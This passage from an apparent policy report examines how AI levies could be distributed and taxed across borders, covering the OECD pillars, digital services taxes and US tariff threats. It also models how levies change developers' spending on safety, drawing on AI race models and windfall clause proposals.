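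Published accounts make checks like these possible, though DIGITALEUROPE complains that detailed reports on where levy money goes are scarce. EU law has required collecting societies to publish an annual transparency report since the 2016 financial year. The rules prescribe the contents precisely, according to the Austrian music society AKM's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026), and VG Wort's report is more than 140 pages long. But somebody has to act on the figures. VG Wort's payments to publishers were publicly known before 2016, and they stopped only when an author sued. In Greece, an official audit found that the music society AEPI owed rights holders more than €40 million, and the culture ministry withdrew its licence in 2018.

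Direct payment has worked best where the law also fixes the shares. When an American internet radio station plays a recording under the statutory licence, an organisation called SoundExchange pays 45 percent of the royalty directly to the main performers, 5 percent to session musicians and singers, and 50 percent to the owner of the recording. A record company therefore cannot keep the performers' share to recover an advance.

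The Anthropic settlement also combined direct contact with a list of specific books. Its administrator wrote to almost 595,000 potential claimants, and they claimed 91.3 percent of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that participation in American class actions averages below 10 percent by some estimates. Unclaimed money stays in the fund, so Anthropic gains nothing from a low response.

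Most of what developers use for training has no such list. VG Wort partly solves this for online text by having authors put an invisible counter on their pages and paying them once enough people have read them. In 2025 the society counted 37.4 billion visits to 38.9 million texts. The same system could distribute an AI levy to bloggers and freelance journalists, but payments would depend on visits. Writers whose readers now get their answers from a chatbot would have fewer visits and so receive less of the levy meant to compensate them.

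## Taxing AI across borders

People in nearly every country use AI models, but the companies that train the best ones are based in only a few. Irwin and colleagues count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese, and they put Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates in a second tier. The most advanced chips are concentrated in rich countries, and everyone else has to rent them. Whether a country without a developer or a large data centre can tax AI at all depends on where the tax applies.

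### Company, server or customer

Suppose a shipping company in Kenya pays an American developer $100 for access to a model that runs in a Norwegian data centre. The developer pays the data centre $40, spends $30 on research and staff, and keeps $30 as profit. The data centre keeps $10 of its $40 as profit.

| What the government taxes | United States | Norway | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's profit, at 21% | $6.30 | 0 | 0 |
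| The data centre's profit, at 22% | 0 | $2.20 | 0 |
| The sale to the customer, at 3% | 0 | 0 | $3.00 |

Only a tax on the sale leaves Kenya anything. The United States also has a direct stake in Kenya's decision. If the developer absorbs the $3 and deducts it as a cost, its American tax bill falls by 63 cents, so the US Treasury pays about a fifth of the Kenyan levy. (A developer that makes a loss saves nothing at first.)

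Companies can also choose, within limits, which country a sale counts as coming from. Wossnig notes that a British or European customer of OpenAI signs its contract with an Irish subsidiary or the American parent rather than with a taxable business in the customer's own country.

Kenya already has a tax of the third kind. In December 2024 it replaced its digital services tax with one that treats 10 percent of a foreign digital company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxes that amount at 30 percent. The company therefore owes 3 percent of its Kenyan sales, regardless of its actual profit.

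Irwin and colleagues favour taxing AI at the point of sale because countries that only use AI would collect money too. But poor countries spend little on AI, so they would collect little, at least until their businesses use far more of it. Suppose the world spends $200 billion a year on AI models and every country charges 3 percent, which raises $6 billion. If sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 1 percent of the spending, its governments collect $60 million, or about 5 cents per inhabitant. Sharing the same $6 billion equally among the world's people would bring the region about $900 million.

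### A simulated country that imports its AI

Wossnig uses a computer model to estimate what each kind of tax might collect in a future where machines do most of the work. The modelled country resembles Britain and buys its AI from a foreign company, which charges a licence fee on top of the cost of computing power. Local businesses deduct the fee from their profits, so the country collects no corporate tax on it. Once automation is far advanced, the fee amounts to about 13 percent of the country's output every year.

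| Tax in the importing country | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The last column shows a less obvious drawback of importing AI, which is that the foreign owner spends its fees on shares in the country's companies and ends up owning most of them. This result assumes that the owner can only reinvest the money locally. When Wossnig let the owner take all of its fees home as goods, the foreign share fell to zero, but the country then had less investment and about a quarter less output. The tax on departing fees also faces a legal obstacle, since tax treaties usually cap such charges well below 30 percent.

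In Wossnig's simulation, the levy on AI revenue collected 3.7 percent of output whether all of the computing was done at home or four fifths of it was done abroad. He acknowledges that this follows from the way he defined the tax. A levy on what residents buy doesn't depend on where the computers are, so the simulation illustrates the definition and isn't evidence about how companies behave. It does answer the objection that taxing AI only subsidises foreign providers. That objection applies to an American tax on American developers, whose customers can switch to an untaxed foreign model, but it has much less force when a country taxes all the AI its residents buy, from any seller.

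When Wossnig assumed in his model that the foreign owner would offer less AI if it kept less of the fee, output fell to as little as 78 percent of the untaxed level. Revenue was 5 to 25 percent lower than without this response, though it kept rising with the rate up to the highest he tried, 40 percent. A country that gave up a fifth of its output to collect a few percent would lose far more than it gained. Wossnig considers the size of the loss illustrative, because his model magnifies any lasting fall in investment, but the loss is still a reason to prefer low rates.

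All of this describes an economy far from today's. A 10 percent levy can raise 3.7 percent of output only if AI sales equal 37 percent of output. By comparison, Britain's digital services tax raised about 0.03 percent of output in 2025–26.

### The OECD plan

Governments have tried before to agree on taxing companies where their customers are. In October 2021 more than 130 countries accepted a plan negotiated at the OECD. One part, known as Pillar One, would have moved some taxing rights to customers' countries. It would have applied to companies with more than €20 billion of worldwide revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent. Countries would have shared the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin, in proportion to sales. In return, they would have abolished their digital services taxes.

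A developer with sales of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion would have €20 billion of profit above the 10 percent margin, and a quarter of that is €5 billion. A country with 2 percent of the sales could tax 2 percent of that €5 billion, or €100 million, which would raise €25 million at a 25 percent rate. A 3 percent levy on the developer's €2 billion of sales there would raise €60 million. At these rates, the levy raises more unless the developer's margin exceeds 58 percent. In 2026 the plan would have raised nothing from Anthropic, which has enough revenue to qualify but no profit.

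The OECD published a treaty text in October 2023. The treaty could take effect only if the home countries of at least 60 percent of the affected companies ratified it. That was impossible without the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. The treaty has not opened for signature.

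The other part, Pillar Two, is a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of groups with more than €750 million of revenue. If a group pays 5 percent on $1 billion of profit in a tax haven, its home country can collect the missing $100 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect it. Many governments, including those of most EU countries, passed this into law.

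Congress responded in 2025 with a draft clause that would have raised taxes on investors from countries with such rules or with digital services taxes. In June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from both backup rules, and Congress dropped the clause. The wider OECD group, by then 147 countries and territories, approved the exemption in January 2026 on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. A tax haven can still charge the 15 percent itself, and American companies must pay it as others do.

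Countries without a developer lost relatively little from this exemption, because the rules gave the missing tax to the group's home country or shared it out by staff and buildings. A country with only customers would have received almost none of it. The failure of Pillar One was a greater loss for such countries, and it left them with digital services taxes as the main way to tax a foreign company's sales.

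### Canada's retreat

Canada grew tired of waiting for Pillar One and in 2024 passed a 3 percent digital services tax, retroactive to 2022. The first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered three years and would have cost American companies about $2 billion. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would withdraw it.

The parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada exports more than C$500 billion of goods to the United States each year. A government weighing that revenue against that trade will probably give up the tax.

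Canada gained little by dropping its tax. Talks resumed, but on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. In October he ended the talks again over a television advertisement paid for by Ontario. India had dropped its 6 percent tax on online advertising three months before Canada gave in, and by late August it faced American tariffs of 50 percent, half of that for buying Russian oil. Britain kept its tax and still signed a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. These cases suggest that abolishing a tax removes one grievance but doesn't protect a country from tariffs imposed for other reasons.

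### The threat of a 100 percent tariff

On 26 June 2026 Trump wrote that any country that imposed a digital services tax "will immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF on any and all Goods". He added that the tariff would override existing trade agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* that the EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States only a day earlier. The deal limits American tariffs on most European goods to 15 percent.

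Earlier American retaliation was much more modest. In 2021 the US trade representative announced 25 percent tariffs on $887 million of British goods, which would have collected up to $222 million a year, roughly what Britain's tax cost American companies. She suspended the tariffs at once to leave time for the OECD talks, and dropped them after the October agreement. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria kept their taxes in the meantime.

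The new tariff threat may also be hard to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs does not authorise tariffs. A tariff over a digital tax would probably have to rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which first requires an investigation, usually lasting months. Americans would also pay more for European medicines, cars and wine.

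The American complaint is that these taxes single out American companies. *Digital Services Tax* (Peters 2026), a statement by the industry group CCIA, argues that the EU draft treats all nationalities alike on paper but hits mainly American firms because of its thresholds. It also says that the tax would catch European retailers and media groups that earn money from advertising, which somewhat weakens the first point. A levy on AI developers would be more open to this complaint, since most of the companies large enough to owe it are American. Lowering the threshold to include Mistral would make the tax look fairer in Washington but would burden Europe's own leading developer.

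### How Europe split

EU governments had been moving slowly towards a fight over a digital levy. The draft budget that Cyprus presented in June, when it chaired the member states' talks, did not mention a levy on large digital companies (eucrim, *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*). In September, Euronews (2026) reported on a note from Ireland, the next chair, which said that a small group of countries thought the levy worth considering, while several others raised "geopolitical concerns", meaning American retaliation.

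By the summit of 26 November the supporters were more confident. Kitson (2026), in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, lists Spain, Denmark, Italy and France as supporters, though he says they backed national taxes, and Germany as open to the idea if the funding could be arranged in time. Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland were reluctant. The US State Department had repeated its opposition to any EU-wide tax. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which relies on a Politico report, says that leaders were open to a confrontation with Trump and that President Emmanuel Macron recalled that France had supported the levy since 2018.

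Ireland, which could block the tax alone under the unanimity rule, then hardened its position. Its EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, told Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) on 2 December that damaging companies' ability to compete and employ people would be "self-defeating". Three days later, The Irish Times' *‘Severe risk’ proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (2026) reported that the business association Ibec had warned the prime minister, Micheál Martin, about the tax in a letter.

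### Revenue against exports at risk

Simple arithmetic explains much of this split. A levy pays off for a country if its revenue, *R*, is larger than the expected loss from retaliation, *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of a retaliatory tariff and *L* is the yearly loss it would cause. The highest chance of a tariff that a country should accept is therefore *R*/*L*.

If a 100 percent tariff halved a country's goods exports to the United States, and each lost euro of exports cost it 20 cents of income, the country would lose income equal to a tenth of those exports. The loss per euro is only 20 cents because some of the workers and factories would find other customers. The table uses 2024 exports because companies rushed shipments in 2025 to beat the tariffs. It also uses the Commission's revenue estimate of €5.9 billion a year and assumes that this money would reduce each country's payments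 to the EU budget in proportion to the size of its economy.

| | Goods exports to the US | Loss from the tariff | Gain from the levy | Highest acceptable chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU as a whole | €530 billion | €53 billion | €5.9 billion | 11% |
| Germany | €161 billion | €16.1 billion | €1.4 billion | 9% |
| France | €47 billion | €4.7 billion | €0.9 billion | 20% |
| Ireland | €73 billion | €7.3 billion | €0.1 billion | under 2% |

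The assumptions about lost exports are rough, but changing them would shift all four rows together without changing their order. France can accept more than ten times as much risk as Ireland, which exports a lot of medicine to the United States and would receive about 2 percent of the benefit.

Ireland would probably lose even if Trump did nothing. According to *Alarm bells will have gone off in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026), the Irish government worries that more money for the EU from companies such as Google and Facebook could mean less for Ireland. These companies run their European business from Dublin and could deduct the levy from the profits they declare there. If they deducted half of the €5.9 billion in Ireland, at a 15 percent tax rate, the Irish treasury would lose about €440 million a year in tax but save roughly €120 million on its EU contribution.

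Britain keeps all the revenue from its own tax, so with £944 million of revenue and about £59 billion of exports, the same calculation gives a threshold of 16 percent. The British government has evidently judged the risk to be lower than that, or it values not giving in.

The calculation leaves out Europe's ability to retaliate. Since the end of 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to restrict American companies' access to European public contracts and services markets in response to economic pressure. If the law makes a tariff less likely, the levy becomes worth more to every member, but the law also makes any tariff war worse.

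An AI levy would be harder to justify than the digital services tax because it would raise less for the same risk. In the earlier illustration, a 3 percent tax on all of Anthropic's European revenue would raise about $249 million over nine months. Even if other developers brought the total to €1 billion a year, the EU as a whole should accept no more than a 2 percent chance of a 100 percent tariff. An AI levy would be worth the risk only if AI revenue had grown a great deal or the levy were part of a larger bargain.

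### Competition for data centres

Countries that tax servers compete with each other to host them. Suppose a company will build a data centre in either of two countries that suit it equally well. Each country would gain $50 million a year from local wages and business, and each plans a tax of $100 million a year. If one cuts its tax to $90 million, it gets the data centre and gains $140 million a year. The other then has a reason to cut its tax to $80 million. The bidding stops only when the winner is paying the company $50 million a year, which cancels out its gain from wages and business.

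Real governments compete in much the same way. Virginia's sales tax exemption, for example, costs the state more than it brings in. In its February 2026 budget, India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. Sales to Indian customers don't qualify and have to go through an Indian company. India is thus using the tax holiday to attract servers, which companies can put anywhere, while keeping its ability to tax sales to Indian customers, who mostly stay where they are.

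AI servers are easier to move than the facilities of most earlier industries. A developer can train a model wherever power is cheap, and a customer in Berlin barely notices whether an answer comes from Frankfurt or Oslo. Some data must legally stay in a country, and power supply and local opposition limit where companies can build. Still, a country that relies on taxing servers is likely to collect little more than the cost of the strain they put on its grid.

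### The United Nations talks

Developing countries had complained for years that the OECD wrote the world's tax rules for its rich members. At the request of African countries, the UN General Assembly agreed to draft a tax convention of its own. In December 2024 it approved the outline by 119 votes to 9, with 43 countries abstaining. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada voted against, and the EU countries abstained. The American delegation walked out of the first negotiating meeting in February 2025.

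The negotiators are working on the convention and two protocols, which countries can join separately. One protocol concerns taxes on services sold across borders, so it could cover access to AI models. The negotiators are due to deliver the texts to the General Assembly in 2027.

The most likely model for taxing AI across borders is Article 12B, which the UN added in 2021 to its template for tax treaties between two countries. It lets a country tax what customers there pay for automated digital services, at a suggested rate of 3 or 4 percent. Its list of these services includes online advertising and cloud computing. Paid access to an AI model is similar enough to cloud computing that adding it to the list would be a small step. But the article binds only countries that put it into a treaty, and few have done so.

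A majority at the UN can adopt a convention over American objections but cannot bind the United States to it. The convention would still be useful for coordinating the countries that join. If 100 countries charged 3 percent under the same definitions, with agreed rules on where a customer is located, a developer would face one system instead of a hundred, and the US government would find it harder to describe any single country's tax as an attack.

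### What could hold a common levy together

Pillar Two is the best-developed model for a minimum rate. It removes the reward for undercutting, because another country collects whatever part of the minimum a haven doesn't charge. A minimum rate is useful for taxes on developers' profits or data centres, which companies can move abroad. It does much less for a levy on customers, because few of them would move to a neighbouring country to avoid a 5 percent charge. The American exemption shows that a minimum rate can fail to bind the country that matters most.

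A levy at the point of sale needs the least cooperation, because each country can collect it from the developers that sell there and block the sales of those that refuse to pay. Countries that adopt it mostly need protection from retaliation, and acting together helps provide it. A 100 percent tariff on Kenya alone would hardly affect American shoppers. But the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, India and Brazil together supply about two fifths of American goods imports, so a 100 percent tariff on all of them would be a serious shock to the United States.

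Support from many countries does not guarantee that an international levy will be adopted, however. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, were about to adopt a worldwide charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Each government had to consider its own potential losses, as Ireland does now.

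A UN text has no means of enforcement, but control of the chip supply could provide one. NVIDIA designs most advanced AI chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. If the three governments allowed chip sales only to companies that paid the levy, developers could hardly avoid it. But the United States has the most influence over this supply chain, and it has used that influence to take a share of NVIDIA's Chinese sales. Other countries could use chips to enforce a levy the United States opposed only if the Netherlands and Taiwan were willing to defy Washington, and Taiwan depends on American protection. Developers could also avoid the levy by using Chinese chips.

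That leaves a bargain that gives the United States something it wants, because a common levy alone offers it very little. Suppose American developers sell $100 billion a year abroad, and other countries tax those sales at 3 percent. If buyers bear 30 percent of the $3 billion levy, the other $2.1 billion comes from American shareholders and the US Treasury. The United States can already tax sales to its own customers without other countries' agreement.

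A wider AI treaty could offer more, such as one capped rate in place of dozens of national levies, or secure access to foreign markets for American developers in return for a share of the revenue. It might also tie the levy to rules that the United States wants others to follow, for instance on who may buy advanced chips. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. It worked partly because members stopped trading those chemicals with outsiders and richer members paid poorer members' costs.

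The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It requires countries that extract oil or minerals from the outer part of their continental shelf to pay up to 7 percent of the value to an international authority, which shares the money among members. The United States has never ratified the convention, mainly because of its rules on mining the deep seabed. Countries can easily agree to share revenue that nobody is earning yet, but the country that expects to earn the most can still refuse to join.

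### What a country outside the deal would gain

A country can lose money by staying out of a levy on AI customers, whereas with most international agreements it does best by staying out while others carry the burden. For example, a country without a developer might buy $1 billion of AI services a year. If it joins a 3 percent levy and buyers bear 30 percent of it, its government collects $30 million, of which its own businesses and consumers pay $9 million and foreign owners and governments pay $21 million. If it stays out, its customers save $9 million but its government loses $30 million, leaving the country $21 million worse off.

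That result depends on how much of the levy developers pass on to buyers. If buyers paid all of it, the country would only be moving money from its own customers to its treasury, which an ordinary sales tax could do as well without provoking anyone. The argument for a customer-based AI levy in a country without a developer is therefore strongest when developers have large profits to absorb it, which in 2026 they do not.

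Such a country would still have a good reason to stay out if it feared retaliation. If it sold $5 billion of goods a year to the United States, a tariff that cut those sales by a tenth would cost it $500 million, and a chance of about 4 percent of that happening would cancel the $21 million gain. Washington could also offer better tariffs to countries that refused to join. This would be a much cheaper way to break up a common levy than punishing its members, because each country gives up so little by staying out.

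A country that stays out of a common tax on data centres could attract the buildings, and one that stays out of a common tax on developers' profits could attract the subsidiaries that own the models, as Ireland has done with software. Nearly every attractive location would therefore have to join before either tax raised much, whereas a group of large customer countries could start a levy on sales without the rest.

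## What levies do to spending on safety

A levy can also change how carefully AI developers build their models. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time a developer spends on making its models less dangerous, for example by testing them before release. A tax on very large profits reduces what a developer gains by beating its rivals. A revenue levy leaves developers with less cash to spend on safety. A tax on chips or electricity makes computing power more expensive, including for safety research. A government can spend the proceeds on safety, but if it comes to rely on the money, it may hesitate to stop a dangerous product.

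### A smaller prize for rushing

Suppose a developer is competing for a market worth $100 billion in profit. It has a 40 percent chance of winning if it is careful and a 60 percent chance if it skips some tests and releases its model early, but rushing adds a 5 percent risk of an accident that would cost it $300 billion. Rushing raises its expected profit from the market by $20 billion and its expected accident losses by $15 billion, so the developer rushes.

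A 50 percent tax on the prize cuts the average gain to $10 billion. The accident still costs $15 billion on average, so the developer now does better by being careful. Any rate above 25 percent would have this effect. A 3 percent levy on revenue would not. Even if profit were only 30 percent of sales, the levy would take a tenth of the prize and leave an average gain of $18 billion.

If the developer can deduct the accident's damage from its other profits, the tax also halves what the accident costs it, and rushing is again more profitable, by $10 billion to $7.5 billion. The tax then halves the value of both options and doesn't change the decision. Senator Sanders's public stake of half of each company would have the same effect on private shareholders, who would receive half of the prize and bear half of the damage, though the public fund could still vote for caution.

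A full loss offset therefore stops a profit tax from discouraging risky but worthwhile research, but it also stops the tax from discouraging recklessness. Governments could refund failed research and refuse any deduction for accidents. American law already forbids companies to deduct most fines, but usually lets them deduct compensation. In 2015 BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Under the agreement, BP could not deduct a $5.5 billion penalty, but deducting the rest could have saved it about $5 billion in tax.

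Limited liability weakens the effect of a prize tax much more. A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If the developer is worth $60 billion, the accident bankrupts it and other people bear the remaining $240 billion of damage. The average cost to the owners is then only $3 billion, so the tax would have to take more than 85 percent of the prize to make them careful.

| Average gain or cost to the developer, in $ billions | Gain from rushing | Cost of the accident | Better choice |
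|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 15 | Rush |
| 50% tax on the prize | 10 | 15 | Be careful |
| 50% tax on profit above $20 billion, no deduction for the accident | 12 | 15 | Be careful |
| 50% tax on the prize, accident deductible | 10 | 7.5 | Rush |
| 50% tax on the prize, developer worth only $60 billion | 10 | 3 | Rush |

A permanent tax on all profits would also lower the company's value, so its owners would have even less to lose. Compulsory insurance could restore the missing cost if insurers charged a developer $15 billion for rushing. But insurers would have to estimate the risk, and no single insurer could cover $300 billion.

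### A model of the race

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of a race to build very powerful AI. Each firm has a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. At a safety level of 0.4, for example, the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

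The model also includes a measure of how much firms mind losing, which Armstrong et al. call enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A firm values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*.

Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *D*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. A smaller lead or greater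 enmity lowers this level and makes the race more dangerous.

### Adding a Windfall Clause to the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) lets the firms in this model sign a Windfall Clause before they race. A winner that signed donates a fraction *t* of its prize to good causes. Firms may not value these donations fully, so a second number, donation enmity (*d*), measures how bad a firm considers it for the money to go to those causes, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

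The clause makes winning less valuable, since the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 1 − *td*. It also makes losing less painful, because the loser gets some benefit from the donations. The race then works as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

The fraction is below 1 unless firms consider donations as bad as a disaster, so the leader can take more safety precautions. The table shows the effect for a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and donation enmity of 0.3.

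| Share of the prize donated | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8.5% | 57% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 24.5% | 51% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 68% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Giving away 68 percent of the prize doubles the leader's expected payoff, because without the clause a disaster would probably destroy the prize. The rows for 8.5 and 24.5 percent show what O'Keefe and colleagues' 2020 version of the clause would take from companies earning $2 trillion and $15 trillion a year. In this example, that version would make the race only slightly safer.

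Firms may hesitate to sign a clause that also benefits firms that don't sign. Bova and colleagues solve this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

In the early version, firms decide before they know who is ahead. Only a promise to donate the whole prize guarantees full safety, since the eventual lead might be tiny. Every firm then receives 1 − *d*, whoever wins, and signs if this is more than it could expect without a clause. Firms gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23 percent and the average payoff is 0.58, so the firms sign if donation enmity is below about 0.42. With five firms, the chance of disaster is 45 percent and the average payoff is only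 0.33, so they sign at any donation enmity up to 0.67, even if they like the donations less than a rival's victory.

In the late version, firms already know who is ahead. The runner-up accepts any clause that the leader accepts, so agreement depends on the leader. A leader that would otherwise choose safety *s* can find an acceptable clause if donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + *s*), which is never below 0.5. It prefers the weakest clause that makes the race fully safe, which is 68 percent in the table. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to leave once they learned their positions, though the leader might want to weaken the clause. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe, because it has nothing to gain from a clause.

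This is a good argument for sharing the prize, but it assumes a very simple race with a single winner, in which every firm would lose everything in a disaster. It also requires all competitors, including foreign ones, to agree to share. A compulsory tax doesn't need their agreement, but it makes losing less bad for a firm only if that firm values what the government does with the money. A Chinese developer might place very little value on an American tax spent on Americans.

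### Who controls the donations

The result also assumes that the winner and losers value the donations equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an EA Forum post critical of the clause, questions this because the winning company's managers would probably decide where the money goes. Rich people often have political aims, and a huge charitable fund serves those aims almost as well as personal wealth.

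A comment on the post, which the critic endorsed, considers a chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company that makes $100 billion in profits. Without a clause, she has $10 billion to spend as she likes. With a clause that takes half the profits, she has $5 billion for herself and directs $50 billion in charitable spending. She prefers the clause if controlling a charitable dollar is worth more to her than 10 cents of her own money. If she owned only 1 percent of the company, the threshold would be one cent.

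Rival chief executives would have more reason to race, too. Many of them hold shares in other technology companies, so they would gain less if another company won. They might also fear the causes that a political opponent would fund with trillions of dollars.

Commenters replied that an independent trust could distribute the money, as O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested. The critic answered that managers would heavily influence how a company set up such a trust. The overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its foundation gives this some support. Asked about board oversight, the critic said that many technology companies have weak boards and that directors would probably block only gross abuses. Letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings would be better, but shareholders who already give to charity could simply give less.

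The critic proposes fixing the recipients in advance, for example with equal cash payments to everyone. If all developers named the same recipients, winning would bring no extra influence over the money. The objection therefore applies mainly to clauses that let managers choose the causes. It doesn't apply to a tax, because the winner has no special say in how the government spends the revenue.

### When one accident ruins everyone

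The accident example assumes that a careful developer avoids the extra risk. If a rival would rush anyway and cause the same accident, the developer faces the $15 billion average cost whether or not it rushes. That cost therefore doesn't affect its decision, and it still gains $10 billion by rushing after a 50 percent tax.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rival developers who would both suffer a catastrophe whichever of them caused it. As a result, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they release their systems. In the model, two remedies can restore caution. One is to make the developer responsible liable for twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. The other is to share enough of the prize, for instance through windfall clauses, that coming second is no longer so bad. Tan accepts that nobody could collect the liability after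 an existential disaster, but argues that it would still deter developers, because the same failures can also cause smaller accidents and a developer can't know in advance how bad the result will be.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that one developer's caution cannot make the world safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that each developer's research on stronger models adds to a common danger, so a developer that slows down reduces the danger a little. Gan models three developers that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. A catastrophe destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize, which is more likely to go to a developer that arrives early.

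In Gan's main scenario, the prize makes up half of the industry's value. The developers put 50 percent of their computing power into stronger models, pass through the most dangerous stage in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise their joint profit, would lengthen that stage to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. When the prize is only a quarter of the industry's value, the developers put 8 percent of their computing power into stronger models and the risk falls to 49 percent.

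By Gan's formula, a government that wanted to cut the prize's share of the value from a half to a quarter would have to tax away two thirds of the prize and leave the developers' ordinary business untaxed. A tax that took the same percentage of both would change nothing, as in the accident example. This favours a windfall tax with a high threshold over a general tax on AI profits or a public stake in the companies.

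Gan's numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of the competition so that developers would choose the 50 percent research share. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common limit, down from about two thirds. The rest arises because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others, and a smaller prize doesn't change that.

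### Less cash

A developer with plenty of cash has little reason to cut safety work just because it owes a levy. If testing a model was worth the cost before, it usually still is. But a revenue levy can change this for safety work that pays for itself through higher prices. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider whose customers, such as travel agencies, suffer when a chatbot gives bad advice. The customers will pay more for a safer model, but the provider has to bargain over the price and gets only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little in safety. (The model covers everyday errors and not catastrophes.)

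A revenue levy would take part of what a provider earns from spending on safety. Suppose extra safety training costs $10 million and would let the provider charge its customers $10.2 million more. Without a levy, the provider gains $200,000. With a 3 percent revenue levy, it keeps only about $9.9 million of the extra revenue and loses money on the training. A profit tax that let the provider deduct the cost of the training would leave it with a smaller gain.

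Developers without reserves have to cut something to pay a levy. A developer with $1 billion of sales would owe $30 million under a 3 percent levy. If it spent $60 million a year on safety and cut nothing that helped it keep up with its rivals, the levy would halve its safety budget. Anthropic has large reserves, so it would not have to make such cuts.

A levy that slows weaker developers down could also make them more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a race game chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. People playing a game may behave differently from companies, which have lawyers, regulators and customers to consider.

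### More expensive computing power

Safety research uses the same chips as research on stronger models. A tax on chips, training runs or electricity makes both kinds of research more expensive, and its effect on safety depends on which declines more.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and split it into an amount *P* for performance and an amount *S* for safety. Performance is proportional to *P* raised to a power *b*. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, is proportional to *S* raised to a power *a*, divided by performance raised to a power *c*. The exponent *c* determines how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

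Suppose a tax leads a developer to halve both uses, and *a* and *b* are both 0.5. If *c* is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent, because the weaker model is so much easier to control. If *c* is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent. If the odds were 9 to 1 before the tax, the chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 90 to about 93 percent in the first case and fall to about 88 percent in the second. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive computing power makes the world safer only if *c* is larger than *a*/*b*. Nobody has measured *c* for the most advanced models, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

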